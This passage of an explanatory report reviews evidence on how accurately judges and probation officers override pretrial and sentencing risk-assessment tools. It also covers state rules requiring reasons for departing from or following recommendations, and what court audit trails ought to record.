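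A researcher could assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same record. That assumption does not hold if the judge detained someone because of a fact missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Making no assumption is safer, but it leaves a range of possible results too wide to be of much use. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated this range for 62 bail judges in one city. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ran from zero, if every detained person would have failed on release, to 98 percent, if none would have.

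Researchers can partly solve this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. In many courts the judge on duty takes whatever arrests come in, so over hundreds of cases strict and lenient judges see much the same mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 20 that an algorithm ranks as riskiest, and compare the remaining 70 with the 70 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 miss court, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. Everyone in the comparison was released and has a recorded outcome, so researchers don't have to guess how detained defendants would have behaved.

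This method works only if cases are assigned to judges nearly at random. It also fails if the lenient judge is unusually good at identifying dangerous people, because the 90 people she releases would then be unusually safe and make the algorithm look better than it is. Both judges must be trying to prevent the outcome that the researchers measure. Even then, no one knows how the 10 people she detains would have behaved if released.

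### A benchmark from New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used differences in leniency among New York City bail judges to compare the judges with a machine-learning model. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that New York suits this kind of study because judges there decide based on whether a defendant would fail to appear. Kleinberg and his coauthors tried several assumptions about what defendants detained by even the most lenient judges would have done if released.

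According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who cite the 2018 journal version, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent at the same detention rate, or cut detention by up to 41.9 percent at the same crime rate. "Crime" in this study mostly means missed court dates. Both figures are upper limits from simulations in which the model makes every decision. The judges never saw its output, so the study shows how much they could have improved but not what they would have done with the advice.

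It also shows where the judges went wrong. Stricter judges drew their additional detainees from the whole range of risk rather than from the riskiest people whom lenient judges released. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced minor charges and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, did better than the judges. It reproduced their usual patterns without their day-to-day inconsistency, which suggests that much of their case-by-case departure from those patterns was noise.

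Ashesh Rambachan later reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, and the true share could be much higher. Letting the algorithm decide only the cases where judges made systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Whether letting it decide every case would also help depended on how one weighs detention against misconduct.

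### Sixty-two judges who could see the tool

Angelova and colleagues measured actual overrides in 37,855 cases from an unnamed large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and, separately, of being arrested again. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release. They usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

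Some overrides reflect only a judge's wish to release more people than the tool's cut-off allows. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been arrested again had the court released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who was more lenient than the tool but ranked people as it did would get the same result.

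The tool would have released some people whom the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate its failure rate. For each cut-off score, they took everyone at or below it and plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the failure rate among the people that judge released. They drew a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. This gave an estimated failure rate of 13.8 percent for the roughly 84 percent of defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released failed.

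On average, judges' overrides raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the tool at each judge's own release rate. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool (standard error 6.1 points). About 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, but the standard error is 14.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 97 percent. The tool is a simple point system, and a more elaborate machine-learning model would have lowered its failure rate by only 0.4 points.

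If the court had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 percent would have failed, compared with 15.9 percent of the people the judges did release. These figures imply a failure rate of about 9 percent for the detained defendants, which would mean the judges detained the safer people. That conclusion is less certain than the comparison with the tool because the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, which becomes about six points for the small detained group. The detained defendants may therefore have been somewhat riskier than those released.

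The main result does not depend heavily on how the line is drawn. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. The study estimates each judge's net effect, so the result does not mean that 90 percent of overrides were wrong. A judge with a bad total may have made many good overrides, as Judge A did. Judges may not have intended some of the harsh overrides, because the study counts a person who could not pay bail as detained even if the judge expected him to pay.

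In the Dane County trial, however, the PSA on its own would have made more errors than the judge did without it, mostly by recommending cash bail unnecessarily, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A likely reason for the difference is that the mid-Atlantic city had built its tool from its own defendants' records and updated it several times, while Dane County had adopted a national one.

### What the better judges did differently

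About 10 percent of the mid-Atlantic judges beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records, so an auditor could not have identified them from override rates alone. Experience, political party and a law degree made no significant difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though this estimate is rough because there were only 62 judges.

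Angelova and colleagues trace the difference between the better and weaker judges to information that the tool did not use. They modeled how each group usually responded to the facts the tool did use, and the two models performed almost identically. The better judges did better than the model of their own habits, so what they added to the recorded facts was useful. The weaker judges did worse than their model because what they added was mostly noise.

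The written reports show some of this information. Weaker judges were less willing than better judges to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicted failure particularly well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to a victim, although those facts did predict failure. At the same risk score, weaker judges also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often. The better judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with a victim.

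Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey. The better ones said they gave more weight than the others to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less to race, when deciding whether to set cash bail. A judge who checks whether a defendant can pay is less likely to detain him unintentionally by setting bail he can't afford.

Recent events also affected the weaker judges more. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they heard the case of someone accused of committing homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The better judges' rate barely changed after such cases. A different judge had usually released the accused, and the case had no bearing on the defendants who came next. Across all the judges, the additional detentions were mainly of people the tool recommended releasing, and failure rates did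 not detectably improve.

These findings are still a weak basis for training or selecting judges. The "better" group lowered the failure rate by 1.5 points compared with the tool, but it includes every judge whose estimated probability of being worse than the tool was below 90 percent. For most individual judges, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether they do better or worse than the tool. The weaker group raised the failure rate by 3.5 points. Their habitual use of everything in the written reports explains only about one of those points, and the rest remains unexplained.

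### Would judges do better by agreeing more?

The answer depends on which recommendations judges override. Anwar and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, found that about 15 percent of the judges they studied followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. The judges who followed them most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, but the two groups had the same recidivism rate among all defendants assigned to them.

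Because this comparison covers everyone assigned to a judge, including people she detained, it avoids much of the selective labels problem. It is valid only if the two groups of judges had similar defendants. If they did, the harsher judges' additional detentions did not measurably improve safety. The judges who deviated tended to penalize criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool did. Since the tool already counts criminal history, they gave it extra weight for no visible benefit.

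Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before a competitive partisan election, then returned to normal afterward. Misconduct rates changed little, so the judges jailed more people without making noticeably more accurate decisions. A judge worried about headlines has a reason to follow a recommendation to detain whether or not she agrees with it.

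### When the score was known to be wrong

None of these bail studies identifies particular recommendations that were wrong at the time, so they can't show directly whether people catch a tool's mistakes. A software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced such cases. Workers there decide which calls to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For more than a year, they saw wrong scores because some inputs reached the software incorrectly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the original and the recalculated scores.

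The workers caught many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The results of the investigations largely supported their decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low later received services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

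Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated 66 percent of all calls with this label and 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. The lower rate suggests that they noticed some of the mistakes, but they still investigated most of the mislabeled calls. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, since workers investigated about 45 percent of calls overall.

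Bail judges may not do as well. The researchers think it helped that the hotline workers could hear the call and look up the original records, and that they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. A judge with a one-page report and a few minutes has less to check the score against. The wrong scores in the study also all came from incorrect inputs, so the study cannot show whether workers would notice when a correctly calculated score misjudges a family.

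The closest evidence about judges comes from Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. According to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low in violent cases. The hotline workers, whose job is very different, showed the reverse pattern, correcting low scores more readily than high ones.

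### Overrides by officers

Some of the best data on override accuracy concern probation officers. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people on federal probation or on supervised release after prison. A 15-factor tool sorts them into four risk levels, and an officer may change the level with a supervisor's approval. These overrides determine how closely officers supervise someone and do not feed into a judge's decision, so they are indirect evidence about overrides that do. But everyone studied lived in the community, so the researchers could see who had a new arrest whether or not an officer had changed the level.

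Officers overrode the tool in 10.6 percent of cases, nearly always to raise the risk level. Among the people whose level they changed, the tool's original levels predicted a new arrest within two years with an AUC of 0.67. The officers' levels had an AUC of 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Much of the drop came from a policy on sex offenses, under which officers moved nearly everyone it covered to the highest level. Because almost everyone in that group then had the same level, the AUC was only 0.51. Where officers used their own discretion, the AUC fell less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

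Officers had to justify each discretionary override. The most common reason was substance abuse, at 25 percent, followed by mental health, noncompliance and a history of violence. The tool already covered some of these, so officers were counting the same facts twice, as the judges in the RAND study did with criminal history. An earlier federal study found that people whose levels were changed by officers had new arrests at about the same rate as others with the same original level, so the officers' concerns did not, on average, indicate a higher chance of arrest.

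Close supervision does not seem to fully explain the lower arrest rate among people with an override, though an officer might argue that it prevented the arrests. In a matched comparison, Cohen and colleagues found that people with an override had about 60 percent lower odds of a new arrest than similar people without one, after accounting for the final level of supervision. If supervision were the whole explanation, people under equally close supervision should have had similar rates. Cohen and colleagues also note that the overall arrest rate was 15 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels, but this proves nothing, because both figures describe the same people.

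Smaller studies of other tools mostly also find that overrides reduce accuracy, although in an Ohio youth system the loss was not statistically significant. Officers can still have useful information when their overrides do not help. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers recommended overriding the tool in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always toward detention, and the aggravating factors they noted predicted failure. A court might therefore gain by showing the judge the officer's note next to the original score, instead of letting the officer replace the score.

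### Is rearrest the right yardstick?

All these findings depend on what counts as failure. Arrest records partly reflect where police patrol, and they miss crimes that nobody reports. Missed court dates are more reliable because they depend less on the police. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, so flaws in arrest data alone do not explain their conclusion.

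A bail judge might also accept more missed court dates to prevent a few grave crimes. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. However, they used the lowest available cost within each category, so a murder counted the same as an assault. That is cautious for most purposes, but it underweights the crime a judge may fear most. The results for violent arrests alone address this concern better, although they too provide little evidence about murder because it is rare.

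Judges may have other aims, such as keeping a parent at home with young children. In that city, the law did not allow judges to pursue such aims when setting bail. They could consider a fact only if it bore on the risk of missed court dates or new arrests. A judge who released a riskier defendant out of sympathy was therefore failing at the task the law had set, even if she predicted the risk perfectly. The objection that judges have other aims is stronger where bail law gives them several.

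Later outcomes are a much weaker test of a judge's override at sentencing than at bail. Suppose a 60-year-old accountant has stolen his clients' retirement savings, and a tool recommends probation because he is very unlikely to offend again. A judge who sends him to prison may agree completely with the prediction. She is punishing him for what he did, which the law allows, and his good behavior afterward would not show that she was wrong. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, describes how American sentencing turned away from predicting risk toward deserved punishment, and how risk assessment has since returned. A judge today may have to serve both aims in one sentence, but the tool addresses only risk. For this reason, Angelova and colleagues limit their method to decisions with a known and measurable objective, and say that sentencing is hard to study this way.

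Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if Virginia judges had always followed the sentencing tool's recommendations to divert people from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the simulation, fewer people went to prison and sentences were shorter, but reoffending rose slightly. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, which is a risky assumption because of the selective labels problem. Even if the simulation is accurate, whether the judges were wrong to override depends on how much additional crime is worth accepting for less imprisonment.

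Some sentencing overrides are plainly mistaken. A judge may rely on someone else's conviction, add months for a criminal record that the tool has already counted, or act on a ground that the law forbids. A reviewer can find these errors without knowing whether the defendant reoffends, but only if the judge has explained why she departed from the recommendation.

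## What reasons must a judge give for departing from a recommendation, or for following it?

The requirement depends on the state. A New Jersey judge has to explain a release order that goes against the recommendation, but not one that follows it. In Illinois, a judge has to explain a decision to detain, whatever the tool recommended. Bail judges are short of time, and if only departures need a written explanation, following the tool is quicker.

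### Wisconsin: reasons that hold up without the score

In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let trial judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing for limited purposes. A judge may use a score to help divert a low-risk person from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of supervision, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. These rules are hard to reconcile, since diverting a person from prison is a decision about whether they go there. They make sense if a score can count against sending someone to prison but not in favor of it, though the opinion does not say this explicitly.

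The judge must also name other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed". Wisconsin judges already had to explain their sentences, and the ruling added that the explanation must justify the sentence without relying on the score. This duty applies whenever a judge considers COMPAS, whether or not the sentence fits the score, but the judge does not have to explain why she accepted or rejected the score.

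Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now include a written warning that lists these limits and five cautions:

- The company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
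- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study in Wisconsin.
- The developers built it to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court expected the list of five cautions to change as new research came in. Loomis's judge had not seen the list, but the court upheld the sentence because it concluded the judge had given the score "little or no weight".

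In separate opinions, two justices addressed what a judge should have to say. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That distinction is clear in principle, but a transcript in which the judge mentions the score once might fit either description. Justice Abrahamson would have required every judge who uses a tool to discuss its relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also described how hard this could be, since the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers at oral argument how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and the court had turned down the company's offer of a brief. A trial judge with a full calendar is unlikely to do better, which is one argument for putting the cautions in the report.

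### New Jersey: reasons for departing

New Jersey uses the PSA statewide. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021), a judge whose order is "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" must "provide an explanation in the document that authorizes the eligible defendant's release". This duty does not apply when the judge follows the recommendation. The wording covers only release orders. To detain a defendant, the judge must usually find clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough.

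New Jersey's higher courts have enforced the judge's duty to explain a departure from a recommendation. In *State v. Baker* (2017), the state Supreme Court sent a case back because the trial judge had rejected a recommendation to detain without explaining why in writing.

A judge's written reasons can also fail to explain the departure, as in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017). Police had charged a 20-year-old man with attempting to sexually assault an 11-year-old girl who lived about 100 feet away. The PSA rated his risk of missing court at 1 out of 6 and his risk of a new arrest at 2. The pretrial report nevertheless recommended against release, without explaining how staff had reached that recommendation. As a juvenile, he had committed an attempted sexual assault and twice violated probation, and a court had ordered him confined for three years. The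 state had also put him in its highest risk category for committing another sex offense. His low scores reflected none of this because the PSA does not count juvenile records.

The trial judge released the defendant under home detention and electronic monitoring, and gave the reasons aloud. After the prosecutor appealed, the appeals court ordered the judge to put them in writing. In the written statement, the judge cited the low scores but did not mention the rejected recommendation. The appeals court told the judge to reconsider the case, and held that a juvenile record is a proper consideration and sometimes an especially significant one. The judge needed to address the history that the scores left out, but relied on the scores instead. The judge may still have had a good argument that home detention would protect the girl.

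New Jersey also limits the reasons a judge can give for following a recommendation. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), a second defendant, Hassan Travis, had the lowest possible score on both PSA scales. The report still recommended against release because the charge was first-degree robbery. A court rule had allowed judges to treat such a recommendation as sufficient evidence for detention. The justices rewrote the rule so that a recommendation based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder or a crime that carries a life sentence. Defendants already detained solely on such a recommendation could ask to reopen their hearings.

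In Mercedes's own case, the trial judge's reasons let the New Jersey Supreme Court separate a sound correction from several mistakes, which it could not have done if the judge had written only "score overstates risk". Police found heroin in Mercedes's car when they arrested him on a warrant for a shooting. The PSA for the drug case counted the shooting as a pending charge and gave him a 6 for new arrest. The judge noted that Mercedes had not been on release for the shooting when he picked up the drug charge, and declined to rely on the recommendation against release. The Supreme Court agreed that the shooting did not meet the tool's definition of a pending charge. But the judge had also treated two drug convictions as one, given little weight to nine missed court dates, and discounted the drug evidence because of doubts about an informant, which a judge would normally consider later in the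 case. The justices sent the case back because they could not tell how much these mistakes had affected the result.

### Kentucky and Illinois: reasons for refusing release

Kentucky starts from a presumption of release. The Kentucky Revised Statutes require the judge to consider the risk assessment along with other factors. If the defendant poses a low risk, the judge "shall order the defendant released", either on a promise to return or on an unsecured bond, which costs nothing unless the defendant misses court. The same applies to a moderate-risk defendant, except that the judge must also consider GPS monitoring. The judge decides whether the risk is low or moderate and is not bound by the tool.

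A more general Kentucky statute, *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond*, lets a judge refuse release on recognizance or an unsecured bond if it would not reasonably assure that the defendant returns, or if the defendant is a flight risk or a danger to others. For some drug charges, another Kentucky statute, *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense*, requires a judge who refuses on these grounds to "document the reasons for denying" release.

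Many of the documented reasons have been almost worthless because they repeat the legal test without applying it to the defendant. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026), an article in the Connecticut Law Review, reports that a 2011 reform required Kentucky judges to give written reasons for refusing to follow a recommendation, and that judges would write only "flight risk" or "danger".

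Illinois requires more of a judge who detains someone. Smith quotes the state's requirement for a written finding based on "the specific articulable facts of the case". The finding must also explain why less restrictive conditions would not prevent the threat or flight. The judge may not base detention on a risk tool alone.

In both states, the duty to give reasons depends on the outcome, not on whether the judge agreed with the tool. An Illinois judge who detains someone the tool rated high risk must give reasons even though she followed the tool. If she releases that person, she does not have to write a detention finding, even though she overrode the tool.

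### Virginia: a bill that lost its duty to give reasons

In most felony cases, Virginia judges must file a written explanation if they sentence above or below the state's sentencing guidelines. In 2025 the legislature considered a bill to create a broader duty for AI tools. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, said in WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) that it aimed at "preventing over-reliance" on the tools.

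The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), as Hayes introduced it, applied to decisions on pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole. It would have required a qualified person to review and approve a tool's output before using it, and the record to include the recommendation and "the rationale for its acceptance, modification, or rejection". A judge would therefore have had to give reasons for following a recommendation as well as for departing from it.

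A later version, summarized in Plural Policy's *HB 1642* (2025), dropped that requirement and provided only that a tool's output could not be the sole basis for a decision. The final text omitted that rule too. Legislators accepted changes from the governor, and the bill became law on April 2, 2025, as the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025).

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible official to make the decision. It bars any decision made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker" and lets people raise any objection the law already permits. It defines a tool as any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyzes data to produce recommendations or predictions, which probably includes ordinary scoring software. But it does not require reasons for following or departing from a recommendation, so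 a judge who signs whatever the software recommends, without reading anything else, appears to comply.

The table compares the rules. "If detained" means that the duty depends on the judge refusing release, whatever the tool recommended.

| Rule | Reasons for departing | Reasons for following |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, sentencing with COMPAS | Yes, for the sentence | Yes, for the sentence |
| New Jersey, release orders | Yes | No |
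| Kentucky, some drug charges | If detained | If detained |
| Illinois, pretrial detention | If detained | If detained |
| Virginia, HB 1642 as introduced | Yes | Yes |
| Virginia, HB 1642 as enacted | No | No |

### When someone changes the recommendation first

A duty to explain departures works only if it is clear what the judge departed from. An officer may already have changed the recommendation by overriding the tool's score before the judge sees it. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the state's corrections department expects staff to disagree with a computed score in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the tool does not account for. The company's guide encourages staff to override the score in those cases. The justices cited this practice approvingly and expected judges to use the same discretion.

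Written rules can have the same effect as an officer's override. New Jersey's framework recommends against releasing anyone charged with carjacking, sexual assault or certain other crimes, regardless of the scores. The legislature later extended this approach by requiring staff to recommend against release for specified gun offenses, according to *Directive #08-22*, a notice about the state's pretrial rules.

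A simple count of overrides can therefore be misleading. The judge in the C.W. case departed from the recommendation but agreed with the scores. An auditor would count that as a rejection of the tool, even though the judge may have trusted the scores too much. A judge who accepts an officer's harsher recommendation also appears to be following the tool.

The report should show the original score and recommendation next to the changed version, name the officer or rule responsible for the change, and give the reason for it. The judge can then say whether she disagrees with the prediction, the officer or the policy.

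### What an adequate explanation contains

None of these laws requires everything that a reviewer would need. Together with the court decisions, they suggest that a reasoned override should have six parts:

1. **The recommendation as the judge saw it,** including any upstream override. The judge in the C.W. case left this out.
2. **The decision and its direction.** "Departed" does not tell a reader whether the judge was harsher or more lenient.
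3. **The legal ground,** such as a risk that the defendant will miss court. This can expose an unlawful reason, such as danger to the public in a New York bail decision.
4. **The fact the judge relied on, and its source.** A reviewer needs to know where to look for it.
5. **Whether the tool already counted that fact.** If it did, the judge should explain why the fact deserves more weight than the tool gave it. Otherwise she may be penalizing the defendant twice for the same missed court date.
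6. **Why a milder measure would not do.** If the judge is more lenient than the tool, she should instead explain why the conditions she chose are enough.

Suppose police arrest a 31-year-old man for smashing the windshield of his former partner's car. He has no criminal record. The PSA gives him the lowest score on both scales and no violence flag, and the county's matrix recommends release without supervision. The judge instead orders GPS monitoring, with an alert if he goes near the woman's home. She could fill in the line for reasons like this:

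> Public safety.

Or she could write:

> The report recommended release without supervision (scores 1 and 1, no violence flag), and the officer did not change that recommendation. I am ordering GPS monitoring, which is stricter, because of the danger to a specific person, which our bail statute allows me to consider. On Monday a deputy served the defendant with an order not to contact her. On Tuesday he texted her, "I know when you leave for work." The officer attached a screenshot to his sworn statement, and the defense does not dispute it. The tool does not count threats or no-contact orders. Another no-contact order would not be enough by itself, because he broke the last one within a day.

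A defense lawyer can test nearly every sentence of the longer entry. She might show that the deputy served the wrong person or that someone else had the phone, or argue that the statute does not allow GPS monitoring for this charge. The two-word entry gives her nothing to challenge, because nobody reading the file later could tell whether the judge was thinking of the text message or disliked the man's attitude.

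The longer entry commits the judge to facts that other people can check. It does not prove that she was right, or even that these were her real reasons, since she could have decided first and looked for support afterward. Experiments can address the separate question of whether having to write reasons changes what judges decide.

### What reasons for following would look like

A judge who follows a recommendation can be just as wrong as one who departs from it. The 22-year-old shoplifter described earlier was at supervision Level 4 partly because the PSA counted a pending charge. An entry that reads "Followed PSA" does not show whether anyone checked that the charge was still pending. An adequate one might read:

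> I am following the recommendation of Level 4 supervision (scores 4 and 5, no violence flag, no change by the officer) because of the risk that he will miss court. He missed a date last year although the clerk's log shows two text reminders. The tool counts that missed date, so I have not used the date to go above the recommendation. The scores also count a pending charge, and the clerk confirmed this morning that the case is still open. The defense asked for text reminders alone, but those did not work last time.

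This entry has the same six parts as an override entry. The sentence about the clerk is the most important because it shows that the judge checked an input that could have been wrong. If the case had turned out to be closed, the recommendation would have dropped to Level 3.

The entry also leaves out any claim that the order would have been the same without the scores. The judge in the Loomis case made that claim, but a reviewer can't check it. It is more useful for a judge to give facts that support the order on their own, as Wisconsin requires, and let a reviewer decide whether they are enough.

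If the tool recommends release with no conditions and nobody objects, the judge may only need to note that they checked the record and found no reason to depart from the recommendation. But a judge who follows a recommendation to detain or closely supervise someone should have to write as much as a judge who overrides one.

### Tick-boxes, free text and spoken reasons

Ticking boxes is the fastest way to give reasons, but how much the ticks reveal depends on the wording of the boxes. Smith describes a lawsuit over bail in Cullman County, Alabama, where judges used a form that listed the fourteen factors in state law, plus "Other" and two blank lines. In 2018 a federal district judge held that ticking a factor did not amount to a finding. A tick beside the defendant's "reputation, character, and health" did not show whether these had counted for or against him. A federal appeals court disagreed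 in 2022, reasoning that most of the factors were either present or absent in a case.

The appeals court was deciding only the constitutional minimum. The district judge more convincingly described what a lawyer can learn from the form. Everyone has some kind of character, so a lawyer learns almost nothing from a tick beside "character".

Oklahoma's highest criminal court approved a better form in October 2025, though judges do not have to use it. Many of its boxes contain definite statements, such as "Is unemployed" or "Does not have financial resources available to post bond imposed". Researchers could count these answers across thousands of cases to look for inconsistent treatment. Smith welcomes the form as a reminder and a source of data, but thinks ticking boxes takes less thought than writing. The boxes he describes also do not show where a fact came from or whether a tool had already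 counted it.

In a free-text field, a judge can give the full explanation about the GPS monitor or write only "public safety." Kentucky's experience suggests that many busy judges will choose the shorter entry unless someone sends it back.

Spoken reasons have the advantage that the defendant hears them at the hearing. Many American bail rules accept reasons given either in writing or aloud on the record. In a case about misdemeanor bail in Harris County, Texas, a district court ordered written explanations, but a federal appeals court rejected the requirement in 2018. It declined to make the county produce "50,000 written opinions per year" and held that magistrates need only state specific reasons for each person. But a reviewer may need a transcript of spoken reasons. Smith points out that speech-to-text software can now produce one almost immediately, though with some errors.

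The timing of the reasons matters as well as their form. The judge in the C.W. case wrote reasons eight days after the hearing, when the prosecutor was already appealing. By then a judge has a motive to defend the decision, and the original reasoning may be hard to recover. Dauphin County, Pennsylvania, avoids this by requiring judges to give their reasons on a standard form when they make the decision.

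A combination of checkboxes and written reasons would probably work best. Software could fill in the scores and the recommendation, and the boxes could record the decision, its direction and the legal ground in a form researchers could count. The judge would then type or dictate a short explanation that a defense lawyer could check, covering the facts, their source, any double counting and the milder options.

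### Written reasons for nearly every bail order

Smith proposes that judges give written reasons for every bail decision except release on recognizance, whether or not the court uses a tool. The judge would have to apply the factors in the bail law to the facts of the case and justify the amount of any bail. He suggests a deadline, such as 48 hours after arrest, with automatic release if the judge misses it.

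He deliberately exempts release on recognizance, so a judge under time pressure would have an incentive to release someone rather than write an explanation. New Jersey's rule creates the opposite incentive when a tool recommends detention, because the judge has to explain a release order.

The exemption would leave a gap in the record of overrides. A judge would have to justify following a recommendation to detain, which New Jersey's departure rule does not require, but would write nothing when rejecting that recommendation and releasing the person on recognizance. A court would need at least a short entry for those releases to learn whether its lenient overrides were sound.

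A large county could afford to have magistrates write an explanation like the GPS example above for every defendant, even if its courts are crowded. Harris County had more than 50,000 misdemeanor arrests in 2015, and its bail hearings took one to two minutes each. The GPS explanation is a little over 100 words, which takes about three minutes to type at an ordinary speed. Writing 50,000 of them would take about 2,500 hours, somewhat more than one person's working year. The change would still be drastic for the magistrates, who would spend more time writing about each defendant than they had spent hearing the case.

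Smith accepts that the burden is real but blames it on the number of prosecutions. He argues that if a system would break down because judges had to explain why they were jailing people, it is prosecuting more people than it can treat fairly. He sees the inefficiency as largely the point of the reform, since it would force officials to either do the work or bring fewer cases. This is a reasonable criticism of the system, but it is less help to a defendant who sits in jail while officials decide, so the automatic release deadline is probably the most important part of the plan.

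Boilerplate is a harder problem, because a judge can meet any deadline by pasting in a stock sentence. Smith acknowledges that this has happened in Kentucky, and he cites evidence that judges ignore similar duties even when they have more time. One federal securities law requires judges to make findings about whether the lawyers complied with a procedural rule, but a study found that judges made those findings about 13.5 percent of the time.

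His main remedy is prompt review by a second judge, who could consider only the reasons that the first judge had written down. If those reasons were boilerplate, the second judge would have to release the defendant. The rule could also forbid stock phrases and require specific facts, and auditors could search for repeated wording.

This would work only if the review were automatic or very easy to request. By one estimate cited by Smith, defendants appeal only 8 of every 10,000 misdemeanor convictions, so ordinary appeals would reach very few cases. The reviewing court also has to be willing to act. In North Carolina, an appeals court refused to grant relief for missing written reasons unless the defendant could show that the omission had harmed his case, which is difficult when the judge has not explained the decision.

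Judges in Illinois began giving more specific and detailed explanations after the state's reform, according to early research that Smith cites. The writing requirement may not be the only cause, because hearings also became much longer, which gave judges more time to find specific reasons.

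## What must the audit trail record?

The audit trail should record what information went into the tool, what came out, what the judge saw and when, and what she decided. It should be complete enough for an outsider, such as an appeal lawyer or an auditor, to reconstruct all of this a year after the hearing without relying on anyone's memory. A judge can give careful reasons and still rely on a score based on the wrong facts, and a reviewer can find that kind of error only with a record of the steps that led to the score.

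A record of where each answer came from would settle a conflict between published accounts of a San Francisco case. In July 2017 a judge followed a recommendation based on the PSA and released a 19-year-old man arrested for gun possession, according to WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder* (2017). Police say that he robbed and murdered a 71-year-old man five days later. The district attorney's office said that staff had failed to enter an earlier jail term and that including it would have led to a recommendation to hold him, according to *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*. But ABC7 News reports that the defendant answered "no" to the question about earlier sentences. The remedy depends on where the "no" came from. If staff overlooked an entry in the court file, a second person should check the file. If they took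 the defendant's word, they should stop relying on it, as the PSA's manual now requires.

The *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) from the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, classes any tool that influences bail or sentencing as a substantial risk. It asks agencies to keep "complete audit trails for all system use", to record every override with its rationale, and to make the records available for appeals. The framework does not list the fields a trail should contain, but most follow from the reconstruction test.

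### What to record at each stage

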